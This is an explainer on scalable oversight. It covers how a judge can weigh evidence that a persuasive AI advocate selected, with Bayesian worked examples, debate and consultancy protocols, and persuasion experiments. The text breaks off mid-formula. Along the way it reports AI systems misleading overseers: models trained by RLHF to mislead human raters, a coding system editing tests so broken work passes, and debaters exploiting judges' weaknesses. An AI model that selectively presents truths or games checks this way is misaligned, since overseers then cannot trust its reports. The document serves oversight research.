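# How a judge can interpret evidence chosen by a persuasive AI

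## The problem of evidence chosen by an interested party

People often have to decide a question using evidence that someone else chose. A juror hears what the lawyers present, and a house buyer sees the rooms the agent likes to show. Whoever chooses the evidence usually has a stake in the outcome, and can lead an honest listener to a false belief without lying. This is an old problem in law and economics, and AI safety researchers have taken it up because people now rely on AI systems to explain and defend work that is hard to check.

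Here, the *judge* is the person or model that must decide a question from evidence that others present. An *advocate* is a person or AI that gains if the judge reaches a particular conclusion, whether or not it is true.

### The clever arguer

*The Bottom Line*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, illustrates the problem with a parable. Two sealed boxes are up for auction, and one of them holds a diamond. Some outward signs help to indicate which one, though none is conclusive. For example, boxes with diamonds bear a blue stamp more often than empty boxes do. A clever arguer offers to argue for whichever owner pays more, and the owner of box B wins the bidding. The arguer first writes the conclusion, that box B contains the diamond, at the bottom of a sheet of paper. The arguer then lists the blue stamp on box B and every other sign in its favour above the conclusion, and leaves out the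 signs that favour box A. The conclusion therefore depends on which owner paid more, and nothing the arguer writes above it can change that. A curious inquirer instead lists all the signs first, then writes down a probability that depends on them.

*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) then considers a harder case, in which the judge cannot look at the boxes and the law forbids the arguer to lie but does not require the arguer to say everything. Each statement is still valid evidence, since blue-stamped boxes do hold diamonds more often. But if the judge becomes more confident that box B holds the diamond after every true statement, an arguer with enough signs to choose from can make the judge believe anything, so the judge must be weighing the statements incorrectly.

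### Odds, and what to update on

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief on new evidence, is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 75% probability is odds of 3 to 1. The rule is then a multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false.

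In Yudkowsky's example, a biased coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time. Both are equally likely at first, so the odds of a heads bias are 1 to 1. Each head has a likelihood ratio of 2 (two-thirds divided by one-third), and each tail has a ratio of 1/2. Somebody flips the coin ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Three heads double the odds three times, to 8 to 1, which is a probability of 89%.

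That answer may be badly wrong. According to *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, the right probability could be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to mention. The speaker could truthfully report the same three heads in each of the following cases. If the speaker settled on flips four, six and nine before tossing the coin, 89% is correct. If the speaker always names every head, the other seven flips must have been tails, so the odds fall to 1 to 16 and the probability is about 6%. If the speaker wants the judge to believe in a heads bias, can mention only three flips, and picks them at random from the heads, the judge learns only that ten flips produced at least three heads. A heads-biased coin does that 99.7% of the time, but a tails-biased coin also does it 70% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.4 and the probability is 59%.

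So the judge should not update on "the fourth flip was heads". The observation is that *this advocate chose to show* the fourth flip, and the ratio to multiply by is

P(the advocate shows this, if the claim is true) ÷ P(the advocate shows this, if the claim is false)

The Monty Hall puzzle works the same way. A game-show contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides money, and the host opens another to reveal an empty room. If the host always opens an empty door that the contestant did not pick, switching to the remaining door wins two times in three. If the host always opens door 2, regardless of what is behind it, and it is empty, the two remaining doors are equally good. If the host opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the money, the contestant should not switch. People who get the puzzle wrong have usually considered the empty room but not how the host chose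 which door to open.

Evidence chosen by an interested party can still be informative. In the coin example, the probability that the coin was biased towards heads rose slightly, to 59%, because such a coin is somewhat more likely to supply three heads. Yudkowsky warns against answering every unwelcome argument with "that argument was filtered". Somebody who has followed a dispute for years already knows the best points on their own side and has no reason to suppose that the opponent is hiding more of them, so evidence such as the blue stamp keeps its full weight for them. A newcomer who hears only one side is most at risk of being misled.

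### Selection is different from lying

An interested party can mislead by choosing which true statements to present, which leaves a fact-checker no false statement to catch. There is some experimental evidence that this works on people. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had GPT-4o argue for or against it. When the model argued for the theory with no rule about accuracy, belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. In a further study, they told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments, and belief still rose by 4.55 points, although an automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

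The smaller figure reflects more than selection. In about 15% of those conversations the model did not argue for the conspiracy, which lowered the average, and the fact-check still rated 5.9% of the model's claims as plainly false. But in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 5.12 points. Costello and colleagues call this *paltering*, the use of true statements to mislead. They conclude that the truth of each claim may be only weakly tied to the truth of the whole.

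When lying costs nothing, though, persuaders seem to prefer it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found misleading statements without any false ones in only 51 of 3,563 conversations. Selection should matter most where something already punishes lies, and that is the situation that designers of oversight try to create. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, leave lies out of their mathematical model altogether, on the grounds that an opponent can point out a lie and the judge can then test it and penalise it. What remains is the choice among true things. (An advocate can also frame a true item so as to steer its interpretation, a problem that *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) takes up.)

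### Why the overseers of AI meet the problem

*Scalable oversight* is the problem of supervising AI systems that know more or reason better than their supervisors. AI systems now write software on their own and do new mathematics, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) observes that even an expert would find it very hard to judge such a system's full output directly. In the paper's example, a supervisor could miss that a coding system has left a program broken and edited its tests so that they always pass. A supervisor who cannot check everything relies on an account of the work, often supplied by the system that did it.

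Ordinary training can make a model's account of the evidence more persuasive. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs and developers train the model to earn high ratings. If the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, the training rewards outputs that sound right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports this effect in question answering and programming. RLHF raised human approval without necessarily raising correctness, and human evaluators accepted wrong outputs more often afterwards. The model had come to act somewhat like an advocate for its own answers, although nobody had told it to argue for a side.

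Experimenters study a harsher version of this called *consultancy*, in which a single advocate argues to the judge for one answer. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced it using reading-comprehension questions about science fiction stories. The judge could not read the story, but the consultant could, and argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. The consultant could argue freely and show the judge short verbatim quotations, totaling at most about 1.8% of an average story per round. The quotations were genuine, so the consultant influenced the judge by choosing them and arguing from them. Michael and colleagues attribute 52% of the judges' errors in human consultancies to the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence.

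Consultancy was designed as a worst case of RLHF, and a deployed assistant may well be right far more than half the time. But as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is still in a consultancy. Better models alone do not solve the problem. *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises experiments by Khan and colleagues in which judges agreed with stronger consultants more often, and so judged less accurately.

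*Debate* adds a second advocate, so that two AI systems argue, usually for opposing answers, and only one can win. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), then at OpenAI, proposed it as a training method in *AI safety via debate*. A person who cannot do a backflip can still tell whether a robot has done a good one, but some answers contain flaws too subtle for a person to notice. A second system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might also be flawed, and so might the reply. They proposed turning this exchange into a game. Two AI systems see a question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements, after which a human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. For example, if Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali, Alice can object that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob can answer that an expedited one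 takes two weeks. The judge only has to assess the line of argument that the two debaters consider decisive, not every holiday destination. In the original game both debaters may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood, but later experiments usually assign the sides.

The scheme rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues supported this claim with an argument from complexity theory, but left it to experiments to determine whether it holds for human judges. Researchers have since begun to train models this way. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) suggests that, with current models and protocols, debaters will learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses unless the designers restrict them, which is a reason to care how the judge reasons.

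### Two kinds of judge

A *face-value judge* has one such weakness, the mistake in the coin example. It updates on each item of evidence as if the item had turned up at random. Irving and colleagues built one, in effect, for a small test with handwritten digits. They trained an image classifier on randomly chosen pixels and used it as the judge. Two programs saw the whole digit, while the classifier saw only the six pixels they revealed. Neither program could lie about a pixel, but a dishonest one could choose pixels to fool the classifier. The classifier was particularly easy to convince that a 5 was an 8 or that a 4 was a 9. The programs could reveal only inked pixels, so the honest one could not show that a 5 was blank where an 8 would have ink.

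The opponent still helped a good deal. The classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time from random pixels. In debates where the classifier only had to choose between two labels the programs had announced in advance, the honest program won 88.9% of the time. That fell to 74.4% when the classifier chose among all ten digits and the dishonest program could change its claimed label during the debate.

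Kovařík and Carey also assume a face-value judge, noting in a footnote that their judge ignores the possibility that debaters select evidence strategically. In their model, when the items of evidence are independent, each one shifts the judge's log-odds by a fixed amount, because multiplying likelihood ratios means adding their logarithms. Each item supports the claim, counts against it or is irrelevant, and each debater does best by presenting the strongest items for its own side. If only the debater arguing for the claim remains, the face-value judge's belief in the claim only rises. How far it rises depends on how many good items that debater has and how long the judge will listen, and the evidence against the claim has no effect.

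A *selection-aware judge* updates on the fact that this advocate chose these items from everything it could have shown. To work out the two probabilities in the ratio, this judge needs to know four things about the advocate:

- **Its aim.** A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that an arguer secretly in the pay of box B's owner could make a deliberately feeble case for box A. A judge who is wrong about the aim will read the feebleness backwards.
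- **Its knowledge.** If the advocate saw only three flips of the coin, and all three were heads, the report deserves the full 8 to 1. If it saw a hundred, either coin would almost certainly have supplied three heads, and the report is worth next to nothing.
- **Its evidence pool**, meaning everything it could truthfully show or argue on the question. A judge can learn from an advocate only because the pool differs with the truth. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025) builds on the same idea: the true state of the world restricts which arguments each side can make, and the side in the right will generally have more and better ones.
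- **Its selection rule**, such as showing the strongest items up to a limit. In the coin example the difference between "names every head" and "names three heads" was the difference between 6% and 59%.

Another commenter on the essay, "g", said the judge should ask how good a case this advocate would have made if the evidence were evenly balanced. The judge should then believe the advocate's claim more if the actual case is better than that, and less if it is worse.

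People probably do not fully allow for an interested party's selection of evidence unless they are prompted to. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans in which a language model tried to change participants' political views. Some participants first read a short warning that someone can prompt such models to persuade and that the models may present information selectively. Their views changed 48.1% less than those of participants who got no warning. Telling people which side the model would argue made no significant further difference, perhaps because the conversation soon made the side obvious. But the warning did not explain what else the model could have shown or how to tell a strong case from a weak one. Because the topics were political, the experiments also could not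 show whether the warning brought participants closer to the truth.

The evidence pool is likely to be the hardest of the four to know, because the judge mostly sees the evidence selected from it. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022), a theoretical study of senders who choose which data to report, finds that the reported data are harder to interpret because the receiver can't verify what the sender omitted, or even how much data the sender had, a problem that good evidence only partly offsets.

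## Estimating what the advocate could have shown

A judge cannot see an advocate's evidence pool, but it needs only the two probabilities in the likelihood ratio. These are the probability that this advocate would produce a case this good if the claim were true, and the probability that it would do so if the claim were false.

### What the estimate depends on

Suppose an AI system rewrites a company's payments program. The AI reports that the new program handles every transaction as the old one did, and attaches five transactions on which the two programs agree. The judge suspects that the new program may get 3% of transactions wrong.

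The value of the five examples depends mostly on how many transactions the AI tried. If it tried exactly five, it had no choice about which to show. A faulty program would pass all five 86% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 1.16. If it tried ten thousand and picked five that agreed, it could have found five just as easily with a faulty program, so the ratio is 1. The limit of five examples matters too. If the judge could see 200 transactions that the AI had not picked, and the programs agreed on all of them, the ratio would be above 400.

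The AI's aim tells the judge what the AI was looking for. If its training rewarded it for getting work accepted, the judge should assume that it picked the examples. If its training rewarded it for finding faults, five clean examples suggest that it looked for a fault and did not find one. The judge also has to ask which items it can verify. An AI can write "all tests pass" whether or not they do, so that sentence is worth very little unless the judge can rerun the tests. (Whether the advocate has any evidence at all is a separate uncertainty, which matters most when it stays silent.)

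The judge will usually be unsure about some of this. It should then average each of the two probabilities over the possibilities before dividing one by the other. In the coin example, suppose the advocate reports three heads, and the judge thinks it equally likely that the advocate saw three flips or a hundred. Three flips would all land heads 30% of the time with a heads-biased coin and 4% of the time with a tails-biased one, a ratio of 8. A hundred flips would almost certainly include three heads under either bias, a ratio of about 1. The averaged probabilities are 65% and 52%, which give a ratio of 1.25 and a final probability of 56% that the coin is heads-biased. Averaging the two ratios instead would give about 4.5, which is far too high. The report is more likely if the advocate had many flips to choose from, so it is also evidence that the advocate did. It therefore helps to find out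 how much the advocate examined, for example from computer logs that it cannot edit.

### Ways to make the estimate

A judge can use the advocate's record on questions that have since been resolved. If the AI chooses its own side, the share of its past answers that proved right is useful as it stands. If it argues whichever side somebody gives it, that share only reflects the sides it received, so the judge needs separate records of how good its cases were for true claims and for false ones.

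People learn from a track record, but apparently only when someone tells them the right answers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* had participants answer questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discuss five of them with a language model that argued for a predetermined answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to rely on a consistently right assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time, against 38% for the right one. A record also predicts little if the advocate's aim changes. One assistant gave a participant four correct answers in a row, then talked them out of a correct answer of their own.

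When there is no record, the judge can ask experts what proof would exist if the claim were true. It should ask before anybody reads the advocate's case, because readers of a fluent case tend to think it is what they would have expected all along. In the payments example, engineers might say that someone with a sound program could show a clean rerun of last month's transactions 95% of the time, and someone with a faulty one 20% of the time, because some faults would not come up in that month. A clean rerun that the judge can verify has a ratio of 4.75, and raises the probability that the program is sound from 50% to 83%. Experts can estimate what evidence a true claim would produce better than they can estimate how persuasive an argument a capable AI could build without that evidence.

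The judge can measure persuasiveness more directly with a both-sides test. The judge collects resolved questions that resemble the current one. For each question, one copy of the AI argues for the true answer and another argues for the false one, with the same instructions, access to evidence and length limit. Raters who do not know the answers then score every case.

Suppose the AI produces a highly rated case for 90% of the true claims and 70% of the false ones. If it produces one for the claim being judged, the likelihood ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.70, or 1.29, so a judge who started at 50% should move only to 56%, and one who started at 10% should move to 12.5%. Even if the judge can't find anything wrong with the case, the AI can usually do as well for a false claim. Failure to produce a highly rated case should change the judge's estimate much more. This happens for 10% of true claims and 30%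 of false ones, so the likelihood ratio is one-third, and a judge who started at 50% should move down to 25%.

The test needs a fair number of questions. With only 40, the figures above would be 36 and 28 good cases, and chance alone could put the ratio anywhere from about 1.0 to 1.6. It also helps to have another copy argue against the claim on the live question, though the two copies don't answer each other as they would in a debate. If the true side's case received the higher rating in 65 of 100 resolved questions, then a higher rating for the claim's side has a ratio of 65 to 35, or about 1.9.

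The result can mislead in several ways. Questions that people have already resolved may be easier than the one the judge must decide. If the AI argued less hard for falsehoods during the test than it does later, its cases would look more informative than they are. The raters also have to resemble the judge, because a case that experts reject may still convince a layperson.

### Does AI argue as well for false claims?

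Several recent experiments come close to running this test on the public. The largest is the conspiracy-theory research by Costello and colleagues, with 3,996 American participants across four studies. The researchers randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against a theory, and accepted only people who had first rated their belief in it between 25 and 75 out of 100. About nine in ten of the theories failed an automated fact-check, so arguing against a theory is a rough proxy for arguing for the truth. In every version below except the third, the researchers allowed the AI to invent evidence.

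| AI and instructions | Participants | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 1,092 | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 814 | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, accurate statements only | 818 | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,272 across four models | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | as above | 16.1 | 25.3 |
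| Grok 4 | as above | 20.9 | 18.5 |

The fourth model in the last study, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to argue for the theories or argued against them. Belief in the theories fell by 14.0 points when the model was instructed to raise it.

In the first two rows, the difference between the columns is not statistically significant. So when the AI could make things up, an ordinary amount of persuasion was almost no evidence of which side was true. Very large changes of mind were more informative. In the first study, 16% of the people who heard the case against a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. A shift that large would have a likelihood ratio of about 2.3, enough to move a judge from 50% to 70% confidence. Costello and colleagues found this difference in a post hoc analysis, but it appeared again in the last study.

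Ratings of the arguments were less useful. On a five-point scale, participants in the first study gave the arguments for the theories an average of 4.11 and the arguments against them 3.84. If the scores followed a bell curve, and half of the arguments against the theories counted as "highly rated", then about 63% of the arguments for them would too. A high rating would then be mild evidence *against* the claim, with a ratio of about 0.8. This result calls for caution because participants had picked theories they found partly credible, so the AI that argued against a theory was also telling them they were wrong. A combined score of strength, informativeness and tone, pooled across all four studies, also pointed the other way, favouring the case against. These are good reasons for a both-sides test to use raters who have no stake in the answer, and to check that they tend to rate arguments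 for the true side higher.

Restricting the AI to accurate statements favored the truth much more. The instruction cut the effect of arguing for the theories by about two-thirds and left the effect of arguing against them roughly unchanged. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the AI never made the case. But even when it did try, it was only 64% as persuasive as the same model without the restriction. We would expect this if there are fewer true things to say for a false claim. The restriction then removes more of the usable material on the false side, which raises the ratio.

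The AI's willingness to argue was also informative. Under the accuracy rule, it followed instructions to argue against a theory 99.5% of the time and to argue for one 85.2% of the time. An attempt therefore has a ratio of only about 1.2, while a failure to attempt has a ratio of about 1 to 30. GPT-5.2 argued for a theory 21.4% of the time when told to. If it nearly always argued against a theory when told to, its attempts would have a ratio close to 5.

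These figures probably overstate how well the method works. Famous conspiracy theories are widely discussed, so a model may well know that one is false. It may also refuse because of the subject, whether or not the theory is true. A judge cannot rely on either effect when the question is unsolved. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) reports a related pattern, that AI debaters are more persuasive when they argue for what they already believe. This raises the ratio when those beliefs are right but moves it in the wrong direction when they are wrong.

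*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* avoids one difficulty with conspiracy theories, because its questions have known answers and the assistant argues for both right and wrong ones. The first experiment kept 123 students. After four conversations with an assistant that had always been right, a fifth moved their confidence about 45 points towards the assistant's answer. Among the 24 students for whom that last answer was false, confidence moved 46 points. The samples are small, but they show no sign that false answers were less persuasive. Across all four experiments, the paper finds an advantage for true answers only among people who were already very confident in their own answers.

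A sensible starting guess for an unrestricted AI arguing to laypeople is therefore a ratio close to 1. Verified accuracy should raise the ratio, but the models in the table differ too much for a ratio measured on one to be applied to another.

### When the judge does not know the aim

So far the judge has known which side the advocate is on and how hard it is pushing. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2022) represents how hard the advocate pushes with a number, β. In its model, a speaker has several true items and can show one. The speaker shows each item with a probability proportional to *p*^β, where *p* is the probability a face-value judge would give the speaker's conclusion after seeing that item.

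Suppose a speaker can show one of two items, one that would leave a face-value judge at 80% and one that would leave it at 60%. With β = 0, the speaker is neutral and picks each item half the time. With β = 10, it picks the stronger item 95% of the time, and this share approaches 100% as β grows.

In an experiment by Barnett and colleagues, two contestants could see five sticks, and each could show the judge one. One contestant earned money if the judge decided that the sticks averaged more than five inches, and the other if the judge decided they averaged less. The 723 people asked which stick each contestant would show first knew these incentives, but only 67% expected the stick that most favoured the contestant. The value of β that best fitted people's later judgements was 2.26, at which the speaker in the example above would pick the stronger item about two times in three. So even when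 people know an advocate's aim, how it selects evidence may not be obvious.

Outside experiments, the speaker's aim is often private too. Barnett and colleagues explain in an appendix that the judge can then infer the truth and the speaker's bias together. The judge starts with a probability for each combination of the two, such as "the claim is true and the speaker is neutral", and multiplies it by the chance that the speaker would show this item if that combination held. The combinations can include a speaker secretly paid by the other side.

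Suppose that, in the ten-flip example, the speaker is equally likely to be neutral or an advocate for a heads bias. A neutral speaker names three flips settled on in advance, while an advocate names up to three heads and never mentions a tail. The speaker reports three heads. The judge should put the probability of a heads bias at 89% if she knows the speaker is neutral and 59% if she knows the speaker is an advocate. Advocates report three heads far more often than neutral speakers do, so the report raises the probability that the speaker is an advocate from 50% to 84%. Averaging the two estimates with those weights gives a 64% probability of a heads bias, well below the midpoint of 74%.

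Now suppose the speaker reports two heads and a tail. Only the neutral speaker would do that, so the judge can take the report at face value, which gives 67%. This weaker report is more convincing than the stronger one. An advocate who realised this would include a tail whenever it could. But if the judge expected every advocate to do so, the same report would give only 56%.

Barnett and colleagues sketch a speaker who weighs persuading the listener against the risk of seeming biased. Some of their participants had clearly thought of this; one wrote that the plan was to "show some variation to gain trust". Adding such reasoning to the model improved its fit to the data a little, but by less than the margin of error, and they leave the question to future work.

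More direct evidence comes from *Stronger evidence isn't always better* (Perfors, Navarro and Shafto, 2018), which asked 566 people to imagine being a journalist who had interviewed five, ten or fifteen people about climate change or a political candidate. All but one of the interviewees were at least 90% confident in the same claim, and the other was 4% confident. The journalist could quote up to three of them. Most participants included the dissenter, just as often with fifteen interviewees as with five. With fifteen, the average confidence was 87%. Three quotations average about 63% with the dissenter and about 93% without, so leaving the dissenter out would have been more accurate.

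A second group of 571 people read the resulting articles. Their most common opinion was that the journalist was biased when the quotations were unanimous and impartial when the dissenter appeared. The unanimous article was still more persuasive, as readers put the claim at 82.8% without the dissenter and 69.0% with one. On these figures, an advocate who cares about a single verdict should show its strongest evidence and accept looking biased. Holding some back makes sense for an advocate who must face the same judge again, or whose employer cares about its reputation.

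The participants were playing journalists who wanted readers to trust them, so they were not strictly advocates. Perfors and colleagues also offer other explanations for including the dissenter, such as a wish to show the full range of opinion. Still, the result is relevant to modelling an AI advocate. If the AI's training rewarded each verdict separately, a judge can reasonably guess that it shows its strongest item. If its training rewarded long-run approval, it may hold that item back, so a judge who sees only a moderate item should be slower to conclude that nothing stronger exists.

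### Whether a judge can do this consistently

Each extra possibility adds to the work, and Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, argues that in the most general case no computer could finish it. He makes three assumptions about a listener who hears a series of statements from a speaker. First, the listener gives a nonzero probability to every list of statements that a computer program could produce. Second, the listener is certain that whatever the speaker claims is true, although the speaker may choose what to claim. Third, the probabilities the listener gives to a statement and its negation never add up to more than 1.

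One of the speakers the listener must consider is a program that lists, one by one, all the theorems of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. If the statements keep fitting this description, the listener can become more than 50% confident that the speaker is this program. It must then give every theorem a probability above 50% of eventually being listed. Since the listener believes the speaker, it must also give every theorem, including those nobody has yet proved, a probability above 50% of being true. By the third assumption, the negation of each theorem gets less than 50%. A program that could calculate the listener's beliefs could therefore separate every theorem from every statement that the axioms refute, which logicians have proved no program can do. So the listener's beliefs are uncomputable, even though the speaker's next statement may be easy to predict.

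In the comments, one reader asked why the listener could not just be wrong about a theorem it had not heard yet, and give it a probability of 1%. Demski answered that this would violate the assumption that the listener believes the speaker to be honest. The listener gives more than 50% to a hypothesis under which the speaker will certainly state that theorem, so it must also give the theorem more than 50%. The reader then objected that the problem comes from trying to foresee everything a process will ever produce, and has little to do with filtered evidence or honesty. Demski largely accepted this, but replied that the proof requires honesty, and that standard Bayesian theory does not allow for consequences of a listener's beliefs that the listener has not yet worked out. He had framed the result around filtered evidence because he was thinking about that subject when he found it.

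Demski's listener has an unlimited range of speakers to consider. *The impossibility of rationally analyzing partisan news*, a reply to his essay, claims that there is a practical problem even when the range is limited. It describes two camps of news sources, each with some reliable and some unreliable members. A reader persuaded by one camp will trust most of its sources and distrust most of the other camp's, so a single report could switch the reader from one worldview to the other. The reply also points out that nobody knows a fast general method for updating a network of linked beliefs, even approximately.

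A commenter replied that good approximations can be computed quickly as long as no belief in the network comes too close to 0 or 1. Another asked for a mathematical definition of the network and a proof. The essay contains neither. It cites hardness results for networks in general and asserts that the two-camp network is one of the hard ones.

A judge that only approximates can avoid Demski's difficulty, because deciding one question doesn't require a probability for everything the advocate might say. The judge only needs to know how often this advocate produces cases this good for true and false claims, which it can learn by counting past cases on resolved questions. The problem of the two camps is harder to avoid, because a judge's view of the advocate and its view of the claim can reinforce each other. The judge can check for this by repeating the calculation with the advocate somewhat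 more biased and somewhat less. If the verdict changes, the judge should look for evidence that neither side selected. For news, another commenter suggested reading the text of the law or the court's ruling directly.

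## Calculating what a shown item is worth

If the judge knows the advocate's evidence pool and selection rule, it can calculate the likelihood ratio instead of estimating it from past cases. The calculation is short, and it shows that even a true document that supports a claim can make the claim less likely.

### Five documents

Suppose a customer claims that a supplier knew a part was faulty before shipping it. An AI advocate argues for the claim, and its evidence pool is five internal documents. The judge initially gives the claim a 50% probability. If the claim is true, each document has a 40% chance of supporting it, a 40% chance of being neutral and a 20% chance of opposing it. If the claim is false, the chances are 20%, 40% and 40%. In either case, the documents are independent of one another. The advocate has read all five and cannot alter them. It shows the judge as many supporting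 documents as it can, up to three.

A face-value judge gives each supporting document a likelihood ratio of 2 (40% divided by 20%), so each one doubles the odds. A selection-aware judge calculates how often this advocate would show this many documents.

The advocate shows exactly one document when exactly one of the five supports the claim. If the claim is true, the chance of this is 5 × 0.4 × 0.6⁴, or 25.9%, because any of the five could be the supporting document and the other four must not support the claim. If the claim is false, the chance is 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or 41.0%. The ratio of the first chance to the second is 0.63, so the judge's belief in the claim falls from 50% to 39%.

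When the advocate shows three documents, the judge adds together the chances that it had three, four and five supporting documents, because it would show three in each case.

| Documents shown | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Selection-aware judge | Face-value judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8% | 32.8% | 0.24 | 19% | 50% |
| 1 | 25.9% | 41.0% | 0.63 | 39% | 67% |
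| 2 | 34.6% | 20.5% | 1.69 | 63% | 80% |
| 3 | 31.7% | 5.8% | 5.48 | 85% | 89% |

To check the arithmetic, we can use the fact that a judge's average final belief, weighted by the chance of each outcome, must equal its starting belief. Otherwise the judge would have had a reason to start with a different belief. The four outcomes have overall chances of 20.3%, 33.4%, 27.5% and 18.8%. With those weights, the selection-aware judge's final belief averages 50%, which matches its starting belief, while the face-value judge's averages 71%. An advocate can therefore expect to raise the face-value judge's belief just by presenting its case. The average increase is 27 points if the claim is true and 15 points if it is false.

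If each judge accepts the claim whenever its belief is above 50%, the face-value judge accepts 67% of false claims and the selection-aware judge accepts 26%. But the selection-aware judge also rejects more true claims, 34% compared with 8%. Overall, the selection-aware judge is right 70% of the time and the face-value judge 62%.

### Why one true document lowers belief

The single document is still evidence for the claim, with a ratio of 2. But the advocate would have shown a second supporting document if it had one, so the judge also learns that the other four do not support the claim. A document fails to support a true claim 60% of the time and a false one 80% of the time, so each of the four has a ratio of 0.75, and together they have a ratio of 0.75⁴, or 0.316. Multiplying this by the shown document's ratio of 2 gives 0.63, as before.

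This is the *weak evidence effect*, in which belief falls when a supporting item is weaker than the judge expected. The judge initially expected an average of 1.5 supporting documents among the five, but the advocate produced one.

The fall is relative to what the judge believed before the advocate presented anything. It does not mean that the advocate should have kept the document back. Showing nothing would have left the judge at 19%, so an advocate with one supporting document gains 20 points by showing it. (The 19% assumes that the advocate really has read all five documents, and an advocate that may not have searched would deserve a smaller penalty.)

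The figure of 39% is also an average over what the four hidden documents might contain. If all four were neutral, each would have a ratio of 1, and the right belief would be 67%. If all four opposed the claim, each would have a ratio of one-half, and the right belief would be 11%. The 39% is correct on average for cases that look like this one, but it can be badly wrong for a particular supplier.

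### The general formula

Let *n* be the number of documents in the pool and *m* the maximum number the advocate may show. Let *p* be the chance that a document supports the claim if the claim is true, and *q* the chance if it is false. The advocate shows *k* documents.

If *k* is less than *m*, the judge knows that exactly *k* documents support the claim. The number of ways to pick *k* documents out of *n* is the same whether the claim is true or false, so it cancels when the judge divides one probability by the other:

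likelihood ratio = (p ÷ q)^k × ((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))^(n − k)

The first part is the face-value judge's calculation. The second part is the correction for the documents that the advocate did not show. If *k* equals *m*, the judge knows only that at least *m* documents support the claim:

likelihood ratio = P(at least m of n support it, if true) ÷ P(at least m of n support it, if false)

Below the limit, the ratio is above 1 when the share of supporting documents in the pool exceeds a break-even value. For 40% and 20%, that value is about 29%. This is 1.47 documents in a pool of five, so one supporting document lowers belief and two raise it. A single supporting document would raise belief slightly in a pool of three, but lower it in a pool of four or more.

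With the limit kept at three, the size of the pool changes the result a great deal:

| Documents in the pool | Belief after one document | Belief after three documents |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 53% | 89% |
| 5 | 39% | 85% |
| 10 | 13% | 72% |
| 20 | 0.8% | 56% |
| 50 | under 0.001% | 50.03% |

If the pool holds only three documents and the advocate shows them all, the advocate has selected nothing, and the face-value answer of 89% is correct. In a pool of 50, the chance that the advocate can find three supporting documents is very nearly 100% if the claim is true and 99.87% if it is false, a ratio of 1.0013. The three documents therefore prove almost nothing, though they may be just as genuine and damning as those from the small pool. A judge who takes them at face value would still answer 89%.

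An advocate that found only one or two supporting documents among 50 would all but disprove its own claim, but this would happen for only about one false claim in 780. A low limit on how many documents the advocate can show from a large pool therefore usually wastes the judge's time, and raising the limit helps. If the limit were 15 of the 50 documents, the advocate would show all 15 for 94.6% of true claims and 6.1% of false ones. Seeing all 15 would be about 16 times as likely if the claim were true, and would raise the judge's belief in it to 94%.

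The judge also needs reasonable values for *p* and *q*. If documents support a true claim only 30% of the time instead of 40%, showing three documents from a pool of five gives a probability of 74% instead of 85%, and showing one gives 47% instead of 39%. The documents' independence matters as well. If all five repeated one original memo, the advocate would have either five supporting documents or none, and showing three would have a ratio of only 2. A judge who thought that pools of five and 50 were equally likely should move only to 55% on seeing three documents, because three supporting documents are much easier to find in a pool of 50.

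### An advocate that may hold something back

So far we have assumed that the advocate shows every supporting document it has. Suppose instead that it shows each one only half the time, perhaps to look balanced. It then shows exactly one document 41% of the time if the claim is true and 33% of the time if it is false. The ratio is 1.25, so seeing one document now raises belief to 56%. With five documents, seeing only one lowers belief only if the advocate shows more than about 69% of its supporting documents. The weak evidence effect therefore depends partly on how often the judge believes the advocate shows supporting documents.

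Barnett and colleagues built a general model of this kind of reasoning. It is a Rational Speech Act model, in which a listener works out what is true by asking why a speaker chose to say this and not something else. The model has three parts.

The *literal listener* is a face-value judge. It keeps every state of the world that is consistent with the item and discards the rest.

The *motivated speaker* knows the true state of the world, *w*, and wants the listener to believe in a particular state, *w\**, which may or may not be the true one. The speaker gives each possible item *u* a score:

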